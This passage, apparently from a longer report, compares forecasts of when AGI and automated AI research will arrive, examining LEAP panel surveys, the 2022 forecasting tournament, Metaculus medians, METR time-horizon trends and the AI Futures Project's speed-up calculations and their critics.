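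Researchers' views about the causes of progress were also uncertain. Grace and colleagues asked how AI progress over the previous decade would have changed if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. By 2026, Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. The two views are only loosely comparable, because they concern different years and the survey question was confusing. Suspiciously many respondents answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress. But if researchers underrated algorithms, they would also have expected slower progress than the field went on to make.

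Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026 and found that AI experts had been more accurate than superforecasters and the general public, although they too had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Knowing the technology seems to help with forecasts a year or two ahead. The researchers' HLMI forecasts looked more than ten times as far ahead, and judging by Todd's comparison, their dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

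## What panels of trained forecasters say

Forecasting panels address some weaknesses of the researcher surveys. Their organisers recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts as well as people who know AI. They ask for reasons along with numbers, question the same people again months later, and specify in advance what would count as a correct answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, the panel that produced the conditional 2050 date, in mid-2025 and surveys it about once a month. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words to explain their answers in the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

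Surveying the same people more than once makes it easier to tell whether they have changed their minds. The date for HLMI in surveys of researchers moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but some of that shift could have come from different people replying. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants changed their answers by no more than one point.

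Forecasts also need exact scoring rules, because events rarely match a forecast neatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. Without such rules, a forecast is hard to score. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) makes this complaint about the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI.

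### LEAP's forecast for AGI

The institute asked about AGI in LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work.

The experts gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave about 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

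To remove the condition, multiply each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 80%:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column reaches 50% in about 2057, the experts' unconditional median. If the superforecasters' probability rises at the same pace after their conditional median, their unconditional median is about 2054.

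Headlines usually leave out this condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading gave 2050 as the experts' median without mentioning it, and Lee does the same. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment (2026), a company that works with superforecasters, made a similar complaint about an earlier wave, objecting that the institute's short post left out nuance from the full report.

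Multiplying the median answers to two separate questions can give a figure that is well off. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance before 2100. Their chances for 2050, assuming it happens before 2100, are 20%, 50% and 90%, but not necessarily in the same order. The two middle answers multiply to 40%, as in LEAP. Yet the middle panelist's actual chance for 2050 could be anywhere from 25% to 47.5%, depending on who gave which answers:

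| Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if so, first pairing | Result | Chance by 2050 if so, second pairing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| **Middle result** | | **25%** | | **47.5%** |

A forecaster's probability of AGI by 2050 should be no higher than the probability they give when assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, though how much lower is uncertain. Under that assumption, at least half of the experts gave a median date of 2050 or later, so at least half should put the overall probability of AGI by 2050 at 50% or less.

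The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates how widely the panel's views vary. If each end is the median of the panelists' answers, the range reflects a typical panelist's uncertainty but leaves out disagreement between panelists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement between experts.

### When the panel is also the judge

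LEAP's AGI question depends on what panelists will later believe, and a similar question in the first wave had already caused trouble. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

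In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute had not asked for that probability. A fuller analysis came from the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had mixed up these questions:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that panelists will most often choose "rapid" in 2030?
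- What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030?

Panelists had to predict the percentage. A footnote described their answers as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", but the main text presented them as the chance of rapid progress.

Someone with consistent beliefs can give a different answer to each. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid and 20% if it were not:

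0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is therefore 36%, although the expert's chance of rapid progress is only 23%.

Predicting a percentage of panelists is also harder because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same expert expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 15% otherwise. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the weighted average, about 30%. If it penalised the size of the error, unsquared, the best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two results. Few people would work this out during a survey, especially when the question was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread it.

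The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question the experts were asked, but readers can't infer from it how likely the experts themselves think rapid progress is. Nobody knows how many of them answered a different question instead.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking panelists to predict the panel's later opinion. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Karger also imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' verdict separates his own fixed view from his forecast of theirs. titotal replied that one number cannot separate them. One panelist might say 50% because they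 think rapid progress is as likely as not, and another because they expect the panel's votes to be more or less random. titotal recommended asking panelists for their own probability as well as a prediction the institute can score.

The AGI question avoids the worst of these problems. Panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, not the expected percentage of votes, so 80% really is a probability. But it is the probability of a verdict, which is not quite the probability of AGI. Suppose an expert gives AGI an 85% chance before 2100, thinks the panel would recognise it 92% of the time, and sees a 10% chance that the panel would declare AGI by mistake if it did not exist:

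0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ 80%

The difference is small here, but would be larger for someone who distrusted the panel. People might also not agree that such a system exists until some years after it appears, since nobody is likely to test it against top professionals in every desk job before forming an opinion. Still, a product that outperformed most lawyers, accountants and programmers at a reasonable price would be hard to ignore for long, so waiting for a majority to agree probably adds years to the date rather than decades.

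Karger's best argument for such questions is also weaker over so long a period. The institute has announced waves of LEAP only through 2028, and a vote in 2050 would require the panel to still exist. Panelists have to imagine who its members will be, and the institute cannot use the outcome to reward accuracy until then. Asking directly about AGI instead would lose little.

A footnote in the institute's summary defines the AGI date differently from the question, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition omits the panel's vote and replaces the 90th percentile with the best people. If some panelists had this definition in mind, the median of 2050 combines forecasts of different events.

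### The 2022 tournament

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for good written reasons. Because the outcomes of long-range forecasts would not be known for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

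In one question, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The median of five specialists is one person's answer, and "all experts" includes people who study nuclear war and disease. The difference between 20.5% and 45.5% is large, but a sample of a dozen or so experts is too small to show what experts in general believed.

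More people answered a question about when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a system that passes four tests. It had to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for 32 to 34 superforecasters and 2046 for 23 or 24 experts. As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while that of the nine AI specialists grew by 35%.

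A survey held after the tournament, with no rewards for accuracy, produced much later dates. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy as profoundly as such a substitution would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. In the tournament, superforecasters who answered both sets of questions had given a median chance of 21% that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050.

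Some of the superforecasters' answers are inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The later deadline includes every year covered by the earlier one, so its probability cannot be lower. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. The wording of the questions evidently affected even practiced forecasters, as it did in the surveys of researchers.

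By 2026 superforecasters seemed to expect AGI considerably sooner. In the earlier tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. LEAP's superforecasters gave roughly a 40% chance that the panel would agree by 2047 that it exists. The questions and some of the forecasters differ, so comparing these figures doesn't show exactly how far views moved. But a large revision would be unsurprising, because the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

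In 2022, superforecasters put advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but in 2026 their conditional date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP's fourth wave, found that experts usually expected more progress when the groups disagreed, although both had underestimated recent gains on benchmarks. The AGI answers do not follow that pattern, so enthusiasm among AI specialists cannot explain why LEAP's date is as early as 2050.

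### Metaculus

Metaculus has no fixed panel. Anyone can join, choose questions and revise a forecast, and the site combines the results. It has two main questions about general AI, both of which require a single system to meet several conditions:

- **Weakly general AI** must pass a text-based Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match a fairly strong student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.
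- **General AI** must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car, average at least 90% on a set of questions covering many subjects, and solve interview-level programming problems.

In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave median dates of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. For general AI, the 25th and 75th percentiles were March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed.

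The Metaculus forecast is nearly twenty years earlier than LEAP's conditional median and about 27 years earlier than the unconditional estimate, partly because the definitions differ. The robot assembly makes the Metaculus target harder, since LEAP excludes physical work, but the other tests are much easier than outperforming top professionals in every desk occupation. A system could chat for two hours, pass exams and assemble the car, and still be unable to manage a company's audit over several months.

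Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2040 for general AI, while the tournament's superforecasters had 2060 for advanced AI. Hadshar judges the tournament's conditions to be weaker, so the superforecasters expected an easier target to be met twenty years later. People who choose to forecast AGI on a website may expect it sooner than most people do, like the AGI conference participants in the early polls.

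Metaculus also shows how much a median can move without a change of definition:

| Date of forecast | Median for general AI |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The February 2025 figure comes from the question's own page, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020). The October 2025 figure appeared on the page for the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the March 2026 figure. The median date became three years later during 2025, but most of that shift had reversed by late 2026. A difference of two or three years between forecasts may therefore be due mainly to when each was checked.

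The site's forecasts are also not always consistent with each other. The median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different questions cannot strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Even so, combining forecasts from several Metaculus questions could produce a timeline that few of its forecasters expect.

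### Whether LEAP's date is still current

The institute ran LEAP's ninth wave, on risks from AI, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It did not ask the panel for a new AGI date, and it planned to follow with a wave on AI's benefits. In November 2026 Lee was still using the 2050 date from the eighth wave as the panel's forecast.

LEAP's panelists finished answering in May, during a year of rapid progress in AI. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October, which almost nobody had predicted. Between March and the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast shifted to a date nearly two years earlier, and LEAP's panelists may have changed their minds too.

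A revision of that size would still leave the panel's unconditional median after 2050. Suppose experts kept the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Their median date, assuming AGI does arrive before 2100, would then have to move about seven years earlier, to roughly 2043, for LEAP's forecast to give AGI an even chance by 2050.

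## Dates from measured AI progress and automated research

The earliest current dates come from forecasters who measure how difficult a task AI can do now, extend the trend until AI can do AI research, and then allow for faster progress from that point. Using this method, the AI Futures Project expected in November 2026 that AI research would be automated in 2027, more than two decades before LEAP's date for AGI.

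### Time horizons

The most widely used measurements come from METR, which tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a program can check. METR also pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeed.

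Each agent tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the chance on the curve is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

A horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A horizon also averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

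GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes, 1,500 times as long. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months on average.

The pace has picked up since. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set and measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. The choice of tasks can change the measured pace by about a fifth.

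By May 2026 the best models were reaching the end of METR's scale. On the day it posted a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version of the scale. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months.

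### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours. Since 2^7 is 128, that takes about seven doublings. Starting from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026:

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | 50% horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | January 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | June 2030 |

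An employer would want AI to succeed more than half the time. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, requiring 80% reliability adds 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at one doubling every four months.

An AI with a one-year horizon could not necessarily do a person's job for a year. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project, the colleagues or the history of the code. The tasks also come from only a few fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several factors of ten.

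So the extrapolation gives a date for a test result. To turn that into a date for AI surpassing people, a forecaster has to decide which result would be enough and predict what would happen after AI reached it.

### The threshold in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, a simulation by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, projects the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also projects the level of effective compute at which AI becomes an automated coder, able to replace a leading AI company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways of estimating that level.

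In the original method, which uses METR's time horizons, the forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder would need and works out how much effective compute would produce it. The forecast depends heavily on that guess. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone means the threshold would be reached about six months sooner. Lifland and colleagues now doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

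They prefer the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They estimate today's speed-up and how quickly it is growing, then extend the trend until the engineers contribute almost nothing that the AI could not do alone. The speed-up at that point is easier to guess than the time horizon.

The last method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points its models have gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first built an automated coder. This method is the least direct of the three, because revenue also rises when a company gives customers a larger share of its computers or raises its profit margins.

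### From automated coding to superintelligence

An automated coder can write any program the researchers ask for, but people still have to choose what to ask for. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI follows, and then superintelligence.

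In the simulation, the speed of these later steps depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland disagree about how quickly AI gains it as effective compute grows. On the scale they use, Kokotajlo's estimate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1, which he has since raised to 2.3. Lifland told a reader that putting his 2.1 into Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's simulation lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Both times are much shorter than the decades in the surveys, so the date for superintelligence depends mainly on the date for the automated coder.

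### A date from three numbers

Lifland and colleagues also offer a much simpler calculation that gives similar dates. A speed-up of 1 means that AI is no help at all, so they work with the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially:

time needed = doubling time × log2[(speed-up at the threshold − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's estimates were a twofold speed-up now, an excess that doubles every five months, and a threshold at a twentyfold speed-up:

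5 months × log2(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028.

All three inputs are judgements. For the present speed-up, Kokotajlo had a METR experiment that found 1.04 to 1.2, a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt that covered all AI research work. For the doubling time, he had Anthropic surveys that reported a rise in the speed-up from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three and a half doublings, or about one every two months. He lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and then to five months because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower. The threshold in the full simulation is 32, which he thought was a little too high.

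Changing the inputs shows which of them matter:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Time needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Threshold is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 months | March 2030 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2, threshold is 32 and excess doubles every 10 months | 73 months | September 2032 |

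Even the last row, which makes all three inputs less favourable, gives a date in the early 2030s. As long as the excess keeps doubling at roughly the recent pace, large errors in the other two inputs delay the date by only months.

Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that the time-horizon, speed-up and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three extend the progress of the same few companies over the same few years. If that progress stalls, all three dates will be wrong. The August update also acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs.

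### The intelligence explosion

The later steps take so little time in the simulation for a reason the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

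Good was right that better designers can produce better designs, but each round won't necessarily be quicker than the last, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Suppose the first round takes a year and each round makes research twice as fast. If each round needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and any number of rounds would fit into four years. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

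Computing power could also hold the loop back. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of processors to test them on, most of the ideas have to wait. In a July note about Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics for work that needs more than one input:

research speed-up = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

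If researchers spend half their time coding and AI lets them write eight times as much code, research goes √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. This estimate assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work. METR called that assumption pessimistic, but the example shows how a large gain in one part of the work can lead to only a moderate gain overall.

Some experiments are slow no matter how many processors a company has. A two-month training run delays a brilliant researcher as much as a mediocre one. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time it takes to train a new model with an improved algorithm. Including it made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, third author on the August update, also gave a 25% chance that unforeseen delays of this kind would make the period from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI last at least six months.

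Poor research judgement would be harder to fix. Companies have improved AI at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer immediately, but nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Halstead cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tasks had checkable answers, so the two findings are compatible.

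### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

That growth supports the early dates. The ratio of successes to failures nearly tripled in seven months, from about 0.3 to 0.85. If it kept growing at that rate, the agents would complete about 71% of such tasks by May 2027 and 87% by the end of that year. The improvement may be larger than the raw figures show, since researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as agents get better. In an earlier report, in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

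In the same figures, agents still failed on more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon at most. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

Partial automation has a limited effect on the overall pace. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and the researcher did the rest at the old speed, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46). For it to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of it. The real gain is smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and redo what fails. OpenAI expects the pace of research to increase less than its measures of activity do, and its people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

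### The forecasts of August and November 2026

In August the three forecasters gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of these forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by companies or governments.

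Lifland's median is more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because Lifland allows more for mistakes in the simulation and for shortages of training data. He had done the same with the group's previous simulation, which gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone. His own median at the time was 2030, and by August he thought that later date looked more accurate.

METR then published the assessment that Cotra discussed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's main estimate, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025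 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

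Even so, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives roughly the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

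They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own chart of how much research it had automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a much smaller effect in May.

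All six authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. For Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, that is much earlier than they forecast in August. The six authors' estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of them have a median in 2027 even for this milestone.

Some news articles still cite an outdated, much later forecast from Kokotajlo. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. He made that revision in January and has moved his forecasts earlier in every update since.

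The November forecasts are near the early end of informed opinion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the group had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible, though he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 a little below 30%, nearly double the same writer's previous estimate.

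### Growth that reaches infinity

In 2025 titotal, who later analysed the error in LEAP's report, criticised the calculation behind *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The calculation gave a large weight to the possibility that time horizons were growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

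A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take only 45 more:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months

titotal objected that the starting point and the target then hardly matter. Twenty doublings take about 44 months and thirty take about 48, so a target a thousand times harder adds only four months. With ordinary exponential growth, it would add 50. Someone who accepts the curve gets an early date almost regardless of the data, and titotal thought the case for the curve was weak.

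METR's data at the time supported titotal's position. METR compared several curves with the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Doubling times have since shortened, as they would on a faster-than-exponential curve, but a single change to a faster exponential would look much the same so far.

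The project's reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that people cannot avoid relying on some guess about AGI. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, a large upfront investment whose benefits are spread over a whole career. It makes sense for that person to estimate, even roughly, the chance that AGI arrives before they graduate. This is a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't justify any particular curve. The switch to coding speed-ups is a better answer to titotal, because the three-number calculation gives May 2028 with ordinary exponential growth.

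### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they rarely involve other people. METR acknowledges this and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test checked it. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the older task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for recent models, so succeeding at one or two more could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

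The gap between the two kinds of work may be very large. The Redwood Research post forecast horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but gave less than even odds that AI would fully automate research two years after that. If that is right, a horizon of a working year on METR's original kind of task is weak evidence of when AI can run a research programme.

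METR responded by adding open-ended tasks to its November update. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Defenders of the early dates can also argue that messy work lags behind tidy work by a fixed factor. If horizons on messy work are a hundred times shorter but double just as often, they are less than seven doublings behind, or a little over two years at the four-month pace. The objection supports a date decades away only if progress on messy work is also much slower.

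### Self-reported speed-ups

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The METR experiment that timed developers found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, while Anthropic's staff were soon reporting an average of 4 times and, by October 2026, up to 12 times in informal polls. METR thought its own figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

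Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's assessment, looked for a way to test such claims. In Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he works out what a sevenfold speed-up would imply, because he had needed a speed-up of about that size to explain Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers worked seven times as fast with AI would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best AI. His figures fit a square-root rule, in which fifty times as many people work only about seven times as fast because they cannot divide the work perfectly.

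OpenAI had asked its researchers almost exactly this question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that equals a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3. This excludes what GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full effect of AI is larger, but still far below 12.

Tadepalli suggests that Anthropic may also have been running more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy them more computing power.

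Kokotajlo has a partial reply on self-reports. If staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time, which matters most, is unchanged. Only a growing exaggeration would produce a false trend. The earlier table supports him, since cutting the present speed-up from 2 to 1.2 delays the automated coder by only a year. Tadepalli's objection weakens the November forecasts more, because the METR assessment was the biggest single reason given for the change.

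### What would have to slow for 2050

A 16-hour horizon has to double seven times to reach a working year. If those doublings were spread over the 24 years from May 2026 to the middle of 2050, each would take 41 months, about ten times as long as the recent four months. In the calculation with Kokotajlo's three numbers, the excess speed-up would have to double every five and a half years instead of every five months, about thirteen times slower.

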